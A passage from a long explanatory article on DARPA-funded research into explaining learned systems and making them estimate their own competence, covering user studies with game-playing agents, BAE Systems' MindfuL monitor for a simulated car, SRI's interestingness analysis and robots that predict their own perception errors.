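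Participants also needed a lot of teaching. They had 50 to 100 hours of experience with StarCraft II, and they expected the AI to resemble the polished opponents in commercial games. Some saw a few bad failures and refused to use it again. Others understood an explanation but rejected it because no human player would fail that way. Many described the AI in human terms, saying for example that it was scared of the big enemies when it was just attacking the nearest one. To correct these beliefs, the researchers showed contrasting examples of good and bad play, and had participants read explanations aloud and say what they meant.

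### Oregon State's comparison and its review process

A team at Oregon State University tested which kind of explanation works best. In its 4-Towers game, a tank in the middle of a map chooses which of four quarters to attack. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, in *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, describe an experiment in which 124 people saw one of four versions:

- no explanation
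- saliency maps of the game screen
- reward bars, which split the agent's forecast for each option into types of reward
- both saliency maps and reward bars

The reward bars for one quarter might show a large gain from destroying an enemy and a smaller loss from damage to the tank. During a two-hour session, participants predicted each of 14 decisions before seeing the agent's choice and its explanation. At the end, they wrote down how they thought the agent worked.

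Only the group shown both saliency maps and reward bars wrote significantly better descriptions of the agent than the group shown no explanations. Reward bars helped people predict the agent's next decision more than saliency maps did, but neither helped reliably. Accuracy varied widely from one decision to the next in every group, and nobody seemed to improve with practice.

The researchers wondered whether people struggled to form a coherent picture of the agent because the agent had no coherent model of the game. They built a StarCraft II agent that predicts the results of its actions and searches through a tree of possible futures, and showed the tree to 11 participants. Another 11 saw explanations of an agent without such a model. The first group made 48 comments that drew on the explanations to describe the agent's reasoning, compared with 20 from the second group. This suggests that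 the tree gave people more information they could use to describe the agent's reasoning, though it doesn't show that their comments were right.

The team got its most useful result by changing what people did with the explanations. The team adapted the after-action review, which the US Army developed in the 1970s to learn from exercises. A facilitator first explains the game and the agent's objective. For each decision under review, the user says what should happen, watches what does happen, uses the explanation to work out why, and writes down what they have learned. At the end, the user draws lessons from all the decisions together.

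The researchers then asked experienced strategy gamers with no background in AI to find flaws in the agent's reasoning. Everyone had the same explanations, but only one group followed the review process. That group reported an average of 13.2 problems, compared with 6.3 for the other. To check whether the extra reports were false alarms, the researchers compared the reports with a list of ten real flaws. The review group found a significantly larger share of the ten, and a larger share of its reports were correct.

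These flaws arose naturally, unlike those in Charles River's StarCraft experiment, so this is stronger evidence that ordinary users can find where a learned system goes wrong. The experiment measured the benefit of the process, but it had no group that followed the process without explanations, so it cannot show how much the explanations contributed.

### Radiologists, security testers and drivers

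Rutgers University and GE Healthcare tried explanation by example on an AI that looks for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air leaking into the chest, in X-rays. Their method, Bayesian Teaching, treats an explanation as a short lesson and uses a computer model of a learner to choose its contents. The probability of choosing a set of examples D is:

P(choose D) ∝ P(the learner reaches the intended conclusion, given D) × P(D)

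P(D) is the set's weight before the software calculates what the set would teach. For instance, if two pairs of X-rays start with equal weight, and one would lead the model learner to the intended conclusion 90 percent of the time and the other 30 percent, the software is three times as likely to choose the first. *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (2021) describes lessons that included cases where the AI raised a false alarm or missed a pneumothorax. Such examples can teach a user about the AI's failures as well as its successes.

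The participants were radiology residents with an average of three years' experience. Turek reports that they could predict the AI's answer better than they could tell whether the patient had the condition. Predicting the AI's answer is useful to someone testing it, but a radiologist also needs to know whether the answer is right. The comparison also doesn't measure how much the examples helped, which would require a group that didn't see them.

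In another project, Carnegie Mellon University built a tool for finding "poisoned" image classifiers, which an attacker has trained to give wrong answers whenever a hidden trigger appears in the picture. The tool generates altered images that suggest what the trigger might look like, and the user tests each possible trigger. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than the best automated systems. The user was looking for a specific fault and could check each guess immediately.

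The University of California, Berkeley, let people advise a self-driving system through written rules, which could supply knowledge missing from its training. According to Turek, this made the car safer and increased users' trust significantly more than explanations alone. The gain in safety gives the extra trust some justification.

### The case against explainable AI

The program tested its explanations on people far more than most of the field has. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory searched 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found only 126, or 0.7 percent, that validated their methods with people. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers read only the papers that a keyword search had picked out as making claims about people, and they could have missed some experiments. Still, about half of the papers that claimed people could interpret their methods had not tested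 the claim.

In the position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) raise a more fundamental objection to explanations added to complex systems after training to win users' trust. They argue that a faithful account of a large neural network is too complicated for its users, and an account simple enough to follow must omit or misstate what the network does. If a simple model matched the network completely, people could read that model and the network would no longer be a black box.

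Afroogh and colleagues also cite evidence of harm. In a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, a biased AI that came with explanations lowered accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help the clinicians notice the bias. Other studies found that explanations from language models made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Afroogh and colleagues would rather have experts test AI systems and certify their performance. They compare this to acetaminophen. Clinical trials showed that the drug works, so doctors have used it safely for decades without fully understanding its mechanism.

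The dilemma is a serious problem for explanations of how a network reaches its decisions, but much less so for statements about when a system fails. The one-sentence rule about an odd number of marines was accurate and helped people play better, even though it left out nearly everything about how the network works. Afroogh and colleagues' own proposal to study and verify behavior would produce more statements like it.

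However, certification is reliable only as far as future cases resemble the tested ones, and the comparison with acetaminophen has the same limit. The Amidar agent would have passed any number of tests on the standard board. Explanations that show what a system relies on may help testers decide which unfamiliar cases to try.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

The broadest recent evidence is *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a review of experiments in which people worked with generative AI. It used AI agents to find the experiments and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. It measured each result as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary.

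People with AI did better than people alone, with an average g of 0.53. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, with an average g of −0.35. For example, if a person scores 70 alone, an AI scores 80 alone, and the two together score 76, the person has benefited from the AI but would have done better by accepting all its answers.

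The gains from working with AI, compared with people working alone, were larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues call this analysis exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. Experiments with explanations may also have differed from the rest in other ways. They found that people gained more from AI when it was better at the task than they were. In that situation, explanations could raise scores just by persuading people to follow the AI more often. The larger gains therefore don't show that explanations helped anyone recognize the AI's mistakes.

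The best reply to the critics is that most experiments gave people no chance to learn this. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the 74 studies from an earlier review by Vaccaro's team. That review had found that explanations did not help people working with AI outperform the better of the two working alone. A typical experiment was one session of about 30 tasks, with no practice, and participants were not shown the correct answers afterwards. Only ten of the studies included conditions in which participants found out whether they had been right.

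That feedback seems to matter a great deal. With explanations but no feedback, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they did better (g = 0.30), but that second estimate rests on only 24 results, and the true effect could be zero or slightly negative. None of the studies varied feedback within a single experiment, so other differences between the studies could also explain the gap.

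DARPA's experiments give this idea mixed support. The StarCraft players saw their score after every wave and learned to work around the AI's flaws. In 4-Towers, people saw the agent's actual choice after each prediction, but after 14 decisions they were no better at predicting the next one.

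## DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning program and the BAE system

In 2019, while its Explainable AI program was still running, DARPA started the Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) program. The agency wanted learning systems that could estimate how well they would do a task under current conditions and express that estimate in words. The best-documented result is MindfuL, software that BAE Systems built to monitor a neural network in a simulated car.

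When DARPA announced the program, its manager, Jiangying Zhou, said such estimates should help people decide when to let a machine do its job, when to supervise it, and which machines to send. Engineers normally test a system in advance and tell its users what it can do. According to StratML's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)*, which reproduces much of the call for proposals, DARPA wanted something else because learning systems and the places where they work had become too complex for users to rely on such tests. Users had to supervise the machines closely, which was a poor use of people.

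*Algorithmic Robustness* (2023) lists CAML beside other DARPA programs of the period, including one on defending AI systems against deception and one on systems that keep learning after deployment. Those programs aimed to improve the performance of learning systems, while CAML mainly aimed to predict it.

### What DARPA asked for

The call, which DARPA published on February 19, 2019, divided the work into four technical areas:

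- **Knowledge of experiences.** The system keeps a memory of the conditions it has met. Users define some of these beforehand, such as rain, and the system discovers others.
- **Knowledge of strategies.** The system finds recurring patterns in how it carries out a task, and what those patterns depend on. DARPA's example for a self-driving car was "IF dirt road, THEN drive slowly."
- **Competency-aware learning.** The system combines its experiences and strategies into statements about what it will do and how well.
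- **Demonstrations.** The contractors show that the statements are useful on military platforms.

For the supply robot, the memory might hold records of forty trips through mud, half of them in rain. An analysis of the robot's strategies might show that it steers wide of standing water. The resulting statement could be that in mud after rain, the robot takes a longer route and arrives 60 percent of the time.

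According to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks proposals for CAML program*, DARPA wanted methods that would work for many kinds of learning system, so it ruled out solutions handcrafted for one application. It also would not pay for new robots or other platforms. It would evaluate whether the machine's statements were accurate, not how people perceived them.

The restriction to accuracy made CAML much easier to evaluate than the Explainable AI program. Anyone can check the claim "80 percent in the rain" by counting successes in the rain, without recruiting volunteers or designing a questionnaire. But DARPA's goal was better teamwork between people and machines, and the evaluation would not show whether operators understood the statements or acted on them.

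Four companies won contracts in September and October 2019. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence*, SRI International received $4.7 million, Raytheon BBN Technologies $6 million, Teledyne Scientific & Imaging $5.4 million and BAE Systems $4.9 million. The plan was three years of research, ending with a demonstration by each contractor on its own platform, followed by a year of demonstrations on military platforms.

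CAML was a small program by DARPA's standards. Its four contracts totaled about $21 million, while DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) for applied research lists $18.8 million for Explainable AI in fiscal 2019 alone and a request for $26.1 million for fiscal 2020. CAML has no line under artificial intelligence in that document, or under mathematics and computer science in DARPA's basic research budget. The closest entry in the basic research budget is Foundational AI Science, a new line with a fiscal 2020 request of $16.5 million that included work on measuring the limits of AI systems. CAML may have received some of that money, but the budget does not connect the two, so the contract values are the best guide to the program's cost.

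Neither StratML's text nor the trade press accounts of the call include numerical thresholds, so it is unclear what score DARPA would have considered a success.

### How MindfuL works

BAE Systems developed MindfuL with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. MindfuL is a run-time monitor, a separate component that watches a learned component in operation and warns or intervenes when that component's output is unreliable. BAE announced in *MindfuL™ technology to provide transparency and build user trust* (2020) that it had delivered the first version to DARPA. That version could detect when a learning system had entered an environment it had not trained for. Later versions also estimated how well the system would perform in environments it had trained for.

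*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) describes BAE's main test. The company used Gazebo, a robot simulator, to generate 80,000 images from a car's point of view in conditions including rain, snow, dusk and night. It then trained a neural network based on AlexNet, an image-recognition design from 2012, on half of the images to estimate the distance to obstacles. If an obstacle was within 8 meters, the car had to maneuver around it.

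The simulator supplies the true distance for every image, so BAE could measure the network's errors exactly. Planer and Sierchio use the mean squared error:

MSE = (1/N) × Σ (estimated distanceᵢ − true distanceᵢ)²

An MSE of 9 means the network is typically off by about 3 meters. The measure treats overestimates and underestimates alike, although only overestimates are likely to cause a crash. Planer and Sierchio note that the same approach works with more complicated measures.

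BAE next identified the network's strategies from its internal activity, because a network that only outputs distances has no outward behavior, such as driving slowly or swinging wide, to sort into patterns. Each image activates the network's artificial neurons in a pattern, and BAE's software grouped similar patterns together and treated each group as a strategy. In Planer and Sierchio's example, dark images usually go with strategy 1, and strategy 8 occurs only with sunny images.

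The software also had to find the competence-controlling conditions, which are the features of a situation that change how well the network performs. BAE used a hierarchical Dirichlet process for this, a statistical method best known for sorting documents by topic. Given thousands of news articles, the method finds words that tend to occur together, such as "goal", "coach" and "league", and treats them as a topic. It then describes each article as a mixture of topics, perhaps 70 percent sport and 30 percent business.

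Nobody has to tell the method what the topics are or how many to look for. It assigns each word either to an existing topic or to a new one. In the simplest version, the probabilities before it considers the word itself are:

P(existing topic k) = nₖ / (n + α)

P(new topic) = α / (n + α)

n is the number of words assigned so far, nₖ is the number in topic k, and α is a setting that makes new topics more or less common. If α is 1 and the method has assigned 99 words, 60 of them to sport, the next word has a 60 percent chance of joining sport and a 1 percent chance of starting a new topic. The method adjusts these chances according to how well the word fits each topic, and revises its assignments repeatedly until they change little. Large topics tend to grow, but a new one can appear when the existing ones fit badly. The process is "hierarchical" because each article has its own mixture of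 topics, drawn from a list that all articles share.

In MindfuL, images take the place of articles and conditions take the place of topics. One image might be 80 percent "dark" and 20 percent "wet". Planer and Sierchio got much more useful conditions when they included the network's strategy and performance in the data the method sorted. Images of roads differ in many ways that don't affect the network, so sorting by appearance alone might produce a condition for the color of the buildings.

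This process produces the conditions as unnamed statistical patterns. Someone has to look at the images and decide that a pattern means "dark", and that name may be slightly wrong. For example, the network's errors might actually come from low contrast, which fog also causes.

Finally, BAE trained two more models that take the conditions as input. One predicts which strategy the network will use, and the other predicts how well the network will perform.

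### From "it is dark" to a warning

Planer and Sierchio mention a network that misjudges the distance to an embankment in the dark. MindfuL could produce a warning in that situation. In an example with invented numbers, the network estimates that the embankment is 10 meters away, which is outside the 8-meter limit, so without a monitor the car would continue on its course.

1. MindfuL describes the image as 80 percent dark and 20 percent wet.
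2. It predicts that the network will use strategy 1, as usual in the dark, and checks this against the network's activations. They match. If they had matched strategy 8, which had occurred only in sunshine, MindfuL could have warned that the network was probably using the wrong strategy.
3. It predicts a mean squared error of 9 under these conditions, or a typical error of 3 meters. In sunshine the typical error would be half a meter.
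4. It calculates the risk. If the errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, there is about a 25 percent chance that the embankment is actually within 8 meters. In sunshine, the same estimate of 10 meters would leave a chance of about 1 in 30,000.
5. It compares the risk with the operator's requirement. If the network must detect 99 percent of obstacles in time, a 25 percent risk is far too high, so MindfuL recommends that the driver take over.

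Planer and Sierchio write that MindfuL suggests an alternative when the chance of failure is above 99 percent. This is probably a slip, because a monitor that acted only when failure was almost certain would let through nearly all the mistakes that a 99 percent requirement is supposed to prevent.

The driver needs only a short message. In one of BAE Systems' examples, the system reports that it has navigated obstacles in rain only 100 times, with 80 percent accuracy, and recommends manual override. As in Zhou's example of the two cars, the count matters because after 80 successes in 100 independent trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71 to 87 percent.

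### The second-year results

Planer and Sierchio report results from the program's second year on three of four metrics:

| Metric | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | How well MindfuL identifies the competence-controlling conditions | Above 95% |
| Correctness | How often it predicts the network's strategy correctly | 90% for a single strategy, 100% for a distribution |
| Fidelity | How well its performance estimates match actual performance | 80% with a short summary of conditions, 99% with the full set |
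| Reliability | How often the network meets the operator's requirements | None given |

MindfuL could have scored its 100 percent for correctness without being able to predict what the network would do with a particular image, because the network doesn't always use the same strategy under the same conditions. Suppose the network uses strategy 1 for 90 percent of dark images and strategy 3 for the other 10 percent. A model given only the information that an image is dark can do no better than predict strategy 1 every time and be right 90 percent of the time, but it can predict the 90–10 split perfectly. The score also depends on how close a predicted split had to be to count as correct, which Planer and Sierchio don't specify.

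Knowing the strategy would not help a driver much, because "strategy 1" is a label for a group of activation patterns and does not describe what the car will do, as DARPA's rule about dirt roads does. A monitor can use the label to trigger a warning when there is a mismatch, but the label falls short of the readable descriptions of behavior that DARPA asked for in its call.

Fidelity is harder to interpret. Planer and Sierchio describe it as how often an estimate falls within the expected band of performance. They measure it with the Brier score, where lower is better, but don't explain how they converted that score to a percentage. If they subtracted it from 1, which would be the simplest method, 80 percent fidelity is a Brier score of 0.20, not much better than the 0.25 that an estimator gets by answering "50 percent" every time.

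On the same reading, 99 percent fidelity is a Brier score of 0.01, which can be easy to achieve if failures are rare. When a network succeeds 99 percent of the time, an estimator that always answers "99 percent" also scores about 0.01, without looking at the conditions. Rare failures can't be the whole explanation here, because the short summary described the same network and had much lower fidelity. The full set of conditions probably separated likely successes from likely failures that the summary had grouped together.

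Suppose two-thirds of the streets are lit at night, and the network estimates distance accurately enough in 98 percent of images from lit streets but only 44 percent from unlit ones. Its overall success rate at night is then 80 percent. The statement "at night, 80 percent" is short and perfectly calibrated, but it is too low for every lit street and too high for every unlit one.

MindfuL's estimates were most accurate when they used the full description of the conditions, which was too complex for a person to read easily. This is a problem for a program meant to produce statements that people can understand, but how much it matters depends on when the operator needs the estimate. Once the car is moving, MindfuL can process all the conditions itself and display a single probability, which the driver can act on without reading a list of conditions.

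Before departure there are no images to process, so the operator has to plan with a summary like the one that scored 80 percent. The operator may know only that the trip will be at night and that rain is likely. Zhou had wanted CAML to help people choose which machine to send, a choice made before departure. On these results, MindfuL was better suited to supervising a machine during a task than to choosing one for it. A slightly longer summary, such as "at night on unlit streets", might recover much of the lost accuracy. Planer and Sierchio don't report scores for summaries of intermediate length, so the size of the trade-off between brevity and accuracy is unknown.

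Reliability is the metric closest to what an operator cares about, but it is the only one without a result. Even with a result, reliability alone would not show whether MindfuL makes a car more useful, because a monitor that always recommends manual control will rarely let the network break a requirement. An evaluation would also need to measure how often MindfuL hands control back to the driver unnecessarily.

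### What the simulator leaves untested

To measure coverage, BAE needed a correct list of the conditions that affect the network. This is fairly easy in a simulator, because the engineers choose the rain, snow and light and can check whether the software finds them in the data. A score above 95 percent shows that MindfuL can recover conditions the engineers chose.

Nobody has a complete list of the conditions that matter on a real road. Mud on the lens, oncoming headlights and low sun on wet asphalt can all affect a real camera, but a simulator includes them only if someone thought to program them. The conditions that matter may also be ones no engineer would think of. In Charles River Analytics' experiments with the game Amidar, filling in one segment of the board ruined the agent's play.

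A monitor can give a useful warning about an unfamiliar condition without naming it, by comparing the current image with stored training data and detecting when nothing similar is there. BAE's first version of MindfuL had this ability, which may be the most valuable part of the system outside a simulator. However, none of the four metrics measures this ability, and Planer and Sierchio give no figures for how often MindfuL detected an unfamiliar environment or raised a false alarm.

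Planer and Sierchio write that they measured the network's competence on "the training dataset", which may mean the same 40,000 images that the network had trained on. If so, the network would have made fewer mistakes on them than on new images, and MindfuL would have learned to overestimate the network's competence. BAE could have used the other 40,000 images to check for this, but those came from the same simulator, with the same artificial rain.

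A more demanding test would drive a real car carrying the network and MindfuL through weather that the simulator did not include, using a laser rangefinder to measure the true distances. In 2020 BAE planned to demonstrate MindfuL on prototype hardware by the end of the year, but its published results come from simulation.

### How the program ended

On the original timetable, the research phase would have ended in the fall of 2022 and the demonstrations a year later. DOT&E's *CAML* (2023), a page from the Pentagon office that oversees weapons testing, still described the program in the present tense in March 2023. It named Lael Rudd as the project lead, so the program had changed hands since Zhou started it. DARPA's *CAML* now lists the program as complete. This is consistent with the program having run as planned, and there is no sign that DARPA cut it short or gave up on the idea.

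There is no public final evaluation of CAML. DARPA has not published scores comparing the contractors or an account of the demonstration year, including which military platforms took part and whether the demonstrations happened as planned. This is a serious gap because the final year was supposed to resolve questions that could not be settled in BAE's driving simulations. The Explainable AI program's managers published a retrospective that readers can compare with the program's ambitions, but for CAML there are only the contractors' papers and announcements.

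BAE's role in the final year is also uncertain. The company described its contract as a three-year award, which would cover only the research phase. But in 2022 Planer and Sierchio wrote that their work was continuing, with a focus on improving reliability and helping to control swarms of drones. MindfuL would suit a swarm because one person can't watch dozens of aircraft and needs to know which ones require attention. There is no public record of how that work turned out, or of a military service adopting MindfuL. MindfuL's published tests also fall short of the realistic prototype stage that nearly all of Richardson's successes had reached.

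Even less is public about the two largest contracts. Raytheon (2020) announced that its system would learn by playing a game repeatedly, then move to a simulated search and rescue mission. Users would set the conditions, and the system would recommend actions and estimate its own competence. The company's sample statement describes telling a person from an object at night in the rain, with 90 percent accuracy and over 1,000 attempts. Those figures are the ones in Zhou's self-driving car example, so the statement illustrates the goal and is not a measurement.

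Raytheon described a system that would record the conditions and strategies behind its successful outcomes, but successes alone are not enough to estimate competence. If the supply robot has arrived nine times through mud, the operator also needs to know whether it failed once or ninety times. Raytheon BBN may well have recorded failures too, but it announced only plans, and no results are public. For Teledyne, little more than the contract is public.

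CAML supported more teams than the four that DARPA announced. Charles River Analytics had a project called ALPACA, which used causal models to make a navigating robot aware of its competence. In one example, set in a simple simulated grid world called MiniGrid, a trained agent steers wide when conditions are slippery. This is much closer to DARPA's rule about dirt roads than BAE's activation patterns are, because an operator can picture what the agent will do. A public university in Arizona did a small share of the work, worth $135,030, until November 2022, according to Arizona Board of Regents' *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) project*. DARPA also funded related research at the University of Colorado, including *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023).

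Two other lines of CAML research are easier to follow from public sources. *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio, 2022) describes SRI's method for finding an agent's behavior patterns and the conditions that control its competence. In *New DARPA Project on Competency-Aware Machine Learning* (2020), UT Austin announced work with Charles River Analytics and the University of Massachusetts Amherst on robots that model how well their own perception works in unfamiliar places.

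## Two other ways to map where a learned system fails

BAE's MindfuL could learn when a network would be wrong only if it had the true distance to every obstacle. SRI International, another contractor in the Competency-Aware Machine Learning program, tried to do without correct answers. Its software looks for patterns in numbers that a reinforcement learning agent already computes as it acts, such as its forecast of future reward. Researchers at UT Austin and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, working with Charles River Analytics, used a record of errors but found ways for a robot to collect most of it automatically.

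### What SRI's software measures

SRI calls its method "interestingness" analysis because it picks out moments that a person might want to investigate. *IXDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023) describes a toolkit that applies the method to agents built from neural networks. The user runs a trained agent many times, a thousand in SRI's experiments. At every step, the software turns the outputs of the agent's networks into up to seven scores, each between roughly −1 and 1.

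| Measure | What it captures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Value | How much reward the agent forecasts from here on | The forecast, rescaled |
| Confidence | How strongly the policy favors particular actions | The probability of each action |
| Goal conduciveness | Whether prospects are improving or worsening | The change in the forecast over the last few steps |
| Incongruity | Whether the last step went better or worse than forecast | The reward and two successive forecasts |
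| Riskiness | How much a wrong action could matter | The gap between actions' forecasts or probabilities |
| Stochasticity | How far the outcome depends on chance | The spread of the forecast, if the agent forecasts a range |
| Familiarity | How much experience the agent has of such situations | Agreement among several learned models of the environment |

For an agent that chooses from a fixed list of actions, the formula for confidence is:

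confidence = 1 − 2J, where J = −(1/log n) × Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here n is the number of actions and pᵢ is the probability that the policy gives to action i. J is 0 when the policy always picks the same action and 1 when all actions are equally likely. Suppose the supply robot's policy gives a 70 percent probability to going straight and 10 percent each to turning left, turning right and stopping. J is about 0.68, so confidence is −0.36, even though one action is much more likely than the others. The software can calculate riskiness by doubling the gap between the two highest probabilities and subtracting 1, which gives 2 × (0.7 − 0.1) − 1 = 0.2.

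Incongruity compares a forecast with what happened next:

incongruity = rₜ + γV(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁)

V(s) is the forecast from state s, and r and γ are the reward and discount from the Markov decision process. If γ is 0.9 and the robot forecasts 100 points, loses 1 on the next step and then forecasts 50, the result is −1 + 0.9 × 50 − 100 = −56. The software divides this by the range of rewards in the task.

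None of the seven is a probability of success, and confidence can be especially misleading. One of SRI's agents controlled Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. The agent performed very well and consistently, but its confidence averaged −0.8. An agent that played a StarCraft II scenario averaged about 0 and reached its main objective only 36 percent of the time. The comparison is rough, because Hopper's continuous movements require a different formula. Hopper's score was low because it hardly matters what the foot joint does while the robot is in mid-air, so the policy need not favor one movement. Confidence in the foot joint rose to about 0.3 as the robot prepared to jump.

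To calculate value, the software rescales the forecasts so that the highest one in the recorded runs becomes 1, so even an agent that always fails has moments of maximum value. The forecasts can also be wrong, as they were for the Amidar agent in unfamiliar situations. Familiarity might give a warning there, but of SRI's three test agents, only the Hopper agent had the learned models needed to calculate it.

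### Grouping runs to find the conditions

In SRI's StarCraft II scenario, the agent starts with infantry at the bottom of a map and has to destroy a command center at the top. On the way, it can capture a factory, which usually brings tanks, or a starport, which usually brings aircraft called Banshees. The Banshees can fly over obstacles, and the command center has no defense against them.

Sequeira and colleagues ran the agent on 1,000 random variants. It lost all its units in 25 percent of runs and ran out of time in 39 percent. The researchers then grouped the runs by their scores alone. They compared runs using dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses parts of one sequence to line it up with another. Two runs in which confidence collapses after the agent gets tanks can therefore count as similar even if the collapse comes much later in one.

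The analysis sorted the runs into seven groups, divided most broadly by whether they began with marines or marauders, two kinds of infantry. Value averaged about zero in the two groups where the agent obtained Banshees, compared with −0.39 or lower in the others. In three groups the agent obtained tanks, which then mostly wandered. Average confidence was between −0.25 and −0.37 in those three groups and above zero in every other group. The starting infantry and the type of reinforcements were therefore competence-controlling conditions, and the agent had probably not learned to use tanks. An engineer could train it more with tanks.

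As with MindfuL, people had to identify and name the conditions themselves. The researchers did not report success rates by group, so the analysis does not produce statements such as "with Banshees, the agent wins 80 percent of the time". Riskiness added little, since its average was within 0.13 of confidence in every group.

SRI also grouped runs of Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. The groups matched different stages of the game and different strategies. In one group of 70 runs, the agent cleared the sides of the wall so that the ball bounced around above it and destroyed it from the top. All 70 runs had the same score and lasted exactly 740 steps, and the 63 runs in another group also had identical scores and lengths. Each group was probably one sequence of play repeated, so the thousand runs probably included fewer than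 a thousand distinct games.

### SHAP values

SRI used SHAP values to find which elements of the game were associated with high or low scores. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, divides the credit for a model's prediction among its inputs. It adapts a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members.

Suppose a model predicts the supply robot's confidence, and its average prediction is 0.6. Learning only that the ground is muddy lowers the prediction to 0.3. Learning only that it is dark lowers it to 0.5, and learning both lowers it to −0.2. Mud therefore lowers the prediction by 0.3 if it is learned first and by 0.7 if it is learned after darkness. The average change, −0.5, is mud's SHAP value. The same calculation gives darkness −0.3, and the two values add up to the whole drop of 0.8. With more inputs, SHAP averages over every order in which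 they could be learned.

For StarCraft, SRI described each moment with 529 human-readable features. It trained models made of small decision trees to predict the agent's scores from these features, then calculated SHAP values to measure how much each feature influenced the predictions. The distance to the command center, the health of each army and whether the agent was attacking the command center had the most influence on predicted value. The models predicted goal conduciveness and incongruity too poorly for SRI to use them.

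Researchers can also use the method to examine a single moment. In one run, confidence in using the Banshees dropped suddenly around step 85. The SHAP values and the replay both showed that the Banshees had turned away from the command center while the ground troops were attacking enemy marauders. Sequeira and colleagues concluded that the ground troops had drawn the aircraft into their fight. They suggested keeping ground troops out of combat once the agent has Banshees, but did not test whether this would help.

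That test matters because these SHAP values explain the decision trees, not the agent's network. The trees learn which features tend to occur with low confidence, but those features may not cause the low confidence. Replaying the same moment with different orders for the ground troops would give stronger evidence of the cause.

### What people learned from video clips

SRI tested an earlier version of its analysis with people. Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, recruited 82 participants online and analyzed the answers of 77. They trained three agents to play Frogger, in which a frog must cross a road and then a river. One played well, another was less skilled, and the third was penalized so heavily for drowning that it never crossed the river.

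Participants watched short clips of all three players and judged where each needed practice and whether it could reach advanced levels. The software chose the clips by 11 rules, such as showing the lowest-value moments or the most common situations. No rule gave participants an accurate picture of every player. Clips of low-value moments alone made the best player look worse than it was. A mixture of common and rare situations worked fairly well, but a video with one clip of each of six types worked badly and left participants the least sure of their answers.

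The agent that avoided the river had the most obvious flaw, but people tended to think it needed practice everywhere. The experiment also had no group that watched randomly chosen clips, so it cannot show that SRI's selection was better than chance. The experiment's agents were simpler than the later ones, and several of the measures were different. SRI did not test the newer version on users, and Sequeira and Gervasio say it is meant for designers who are experts in reinforcement learning.

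### Robots that predict their own perception errors

The UT Austin and Amherst researchers studied the narrower problem of how a robot can misjudge what its cameras see. Their two main papers list funding from the National Science Foundation and the same DARPA contract as Charles River Analytics' *ALPACA*.

Their method, introspective perception, leaves the robot's existing perception software alone and adds a neural network that looks at the same images and predicts where the software will be wrong. To train this network, the robot needs examples of past errors. Rabiee and Biswas (2023), in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, describe two ways to collect them without a person labeling images:

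- **A better sensor.** A robot that judges distance with a pair of ordinary cameras also carries a depth camera on some trips. Where the two disagree, the software records an error by the ordinary cameras. In a fleet, only a few robots would need the extra sensor.
- **Consistency over time.** A robot can track its position by following points in its camera images. Once it has worked out how it moved, it can calculate where each point should have appeared. A point on a wall will be close to the right place, but a point on the robot's own moving shadow will not.

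Nobody has to list the causes of error in advance. In the tracking experiments, the network learned to rate shadows, reflections, glare and pedestrians as unreliable, and the tracking software then gave less weight to points in those parts of the image. On campus drives totaling more than 7 kilometers, the robot averaged 621 meters between tracking failures with the method and 357 without it. In a simulated city, the figures were 450 and 313 meters.

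The benefit depended on the conditions. On KITTI, a standard set of driving videos with few difficult scenes, both versions had the same average position error. In two of the simulated drives, the new version lost track more often. It had discarded unreliable points during fast turns and could not find enough good ones to replace them.

The error-predicting network can also fail in unfamiliar places. Rabiee and Biswas tested it on a neural network that estimates distance, using a simulated neighborhood that neither network had seen in training. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed errors and false alarms, fell from 0.69 in familiar surroundings to 0.65 in the new neighborhood. A common alternative, training three copies of the distance network and measuring how much they disagree, scored 0.72 in both places. But it took about 15 times as long to run, which matters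 on a moving robot, and its error probabilities matched the actual errors less well.

### Choosing a safer route

Only some perception errors make a robot fail. Misjudging the distance to a poster on a far wall is harmless, but missing a glass door can cause a collision. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2021) therefore adds a second stage that predicts which errors will lead to failures.

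This stage learns from trips on which a human operator signaled each failure. The software takes the parts of the images that the first stage had flagged just before the signal and labels them with the type of failure. Two networks train on these examples. One processes all the flagged parts of an image together, the other processes each part separately, and the system predicts a failure only if both networks predict one. Splitting the problem into two stages makes good use of scarce data, because crashes are rare but perception errors are common.

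The planner uses a map of places joined by paths, each with a travel time and a probability of failure. It searches for the route with the lowest expected time, including time spent recovering from failures. Suppose a shiny corridor takes 60 seconds to cross, with a 60 percent chance of failure, and a rescue takes 300 seconds. The expected time is 60 + 0.6 × 300 = 240 seconds, so a safe detour of 120 seconds is better.

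Every path starts with a low probability of failure, and the robot updates it after each trip:

L(new) = log(q/(1 − q)) + L(old) − L(start)

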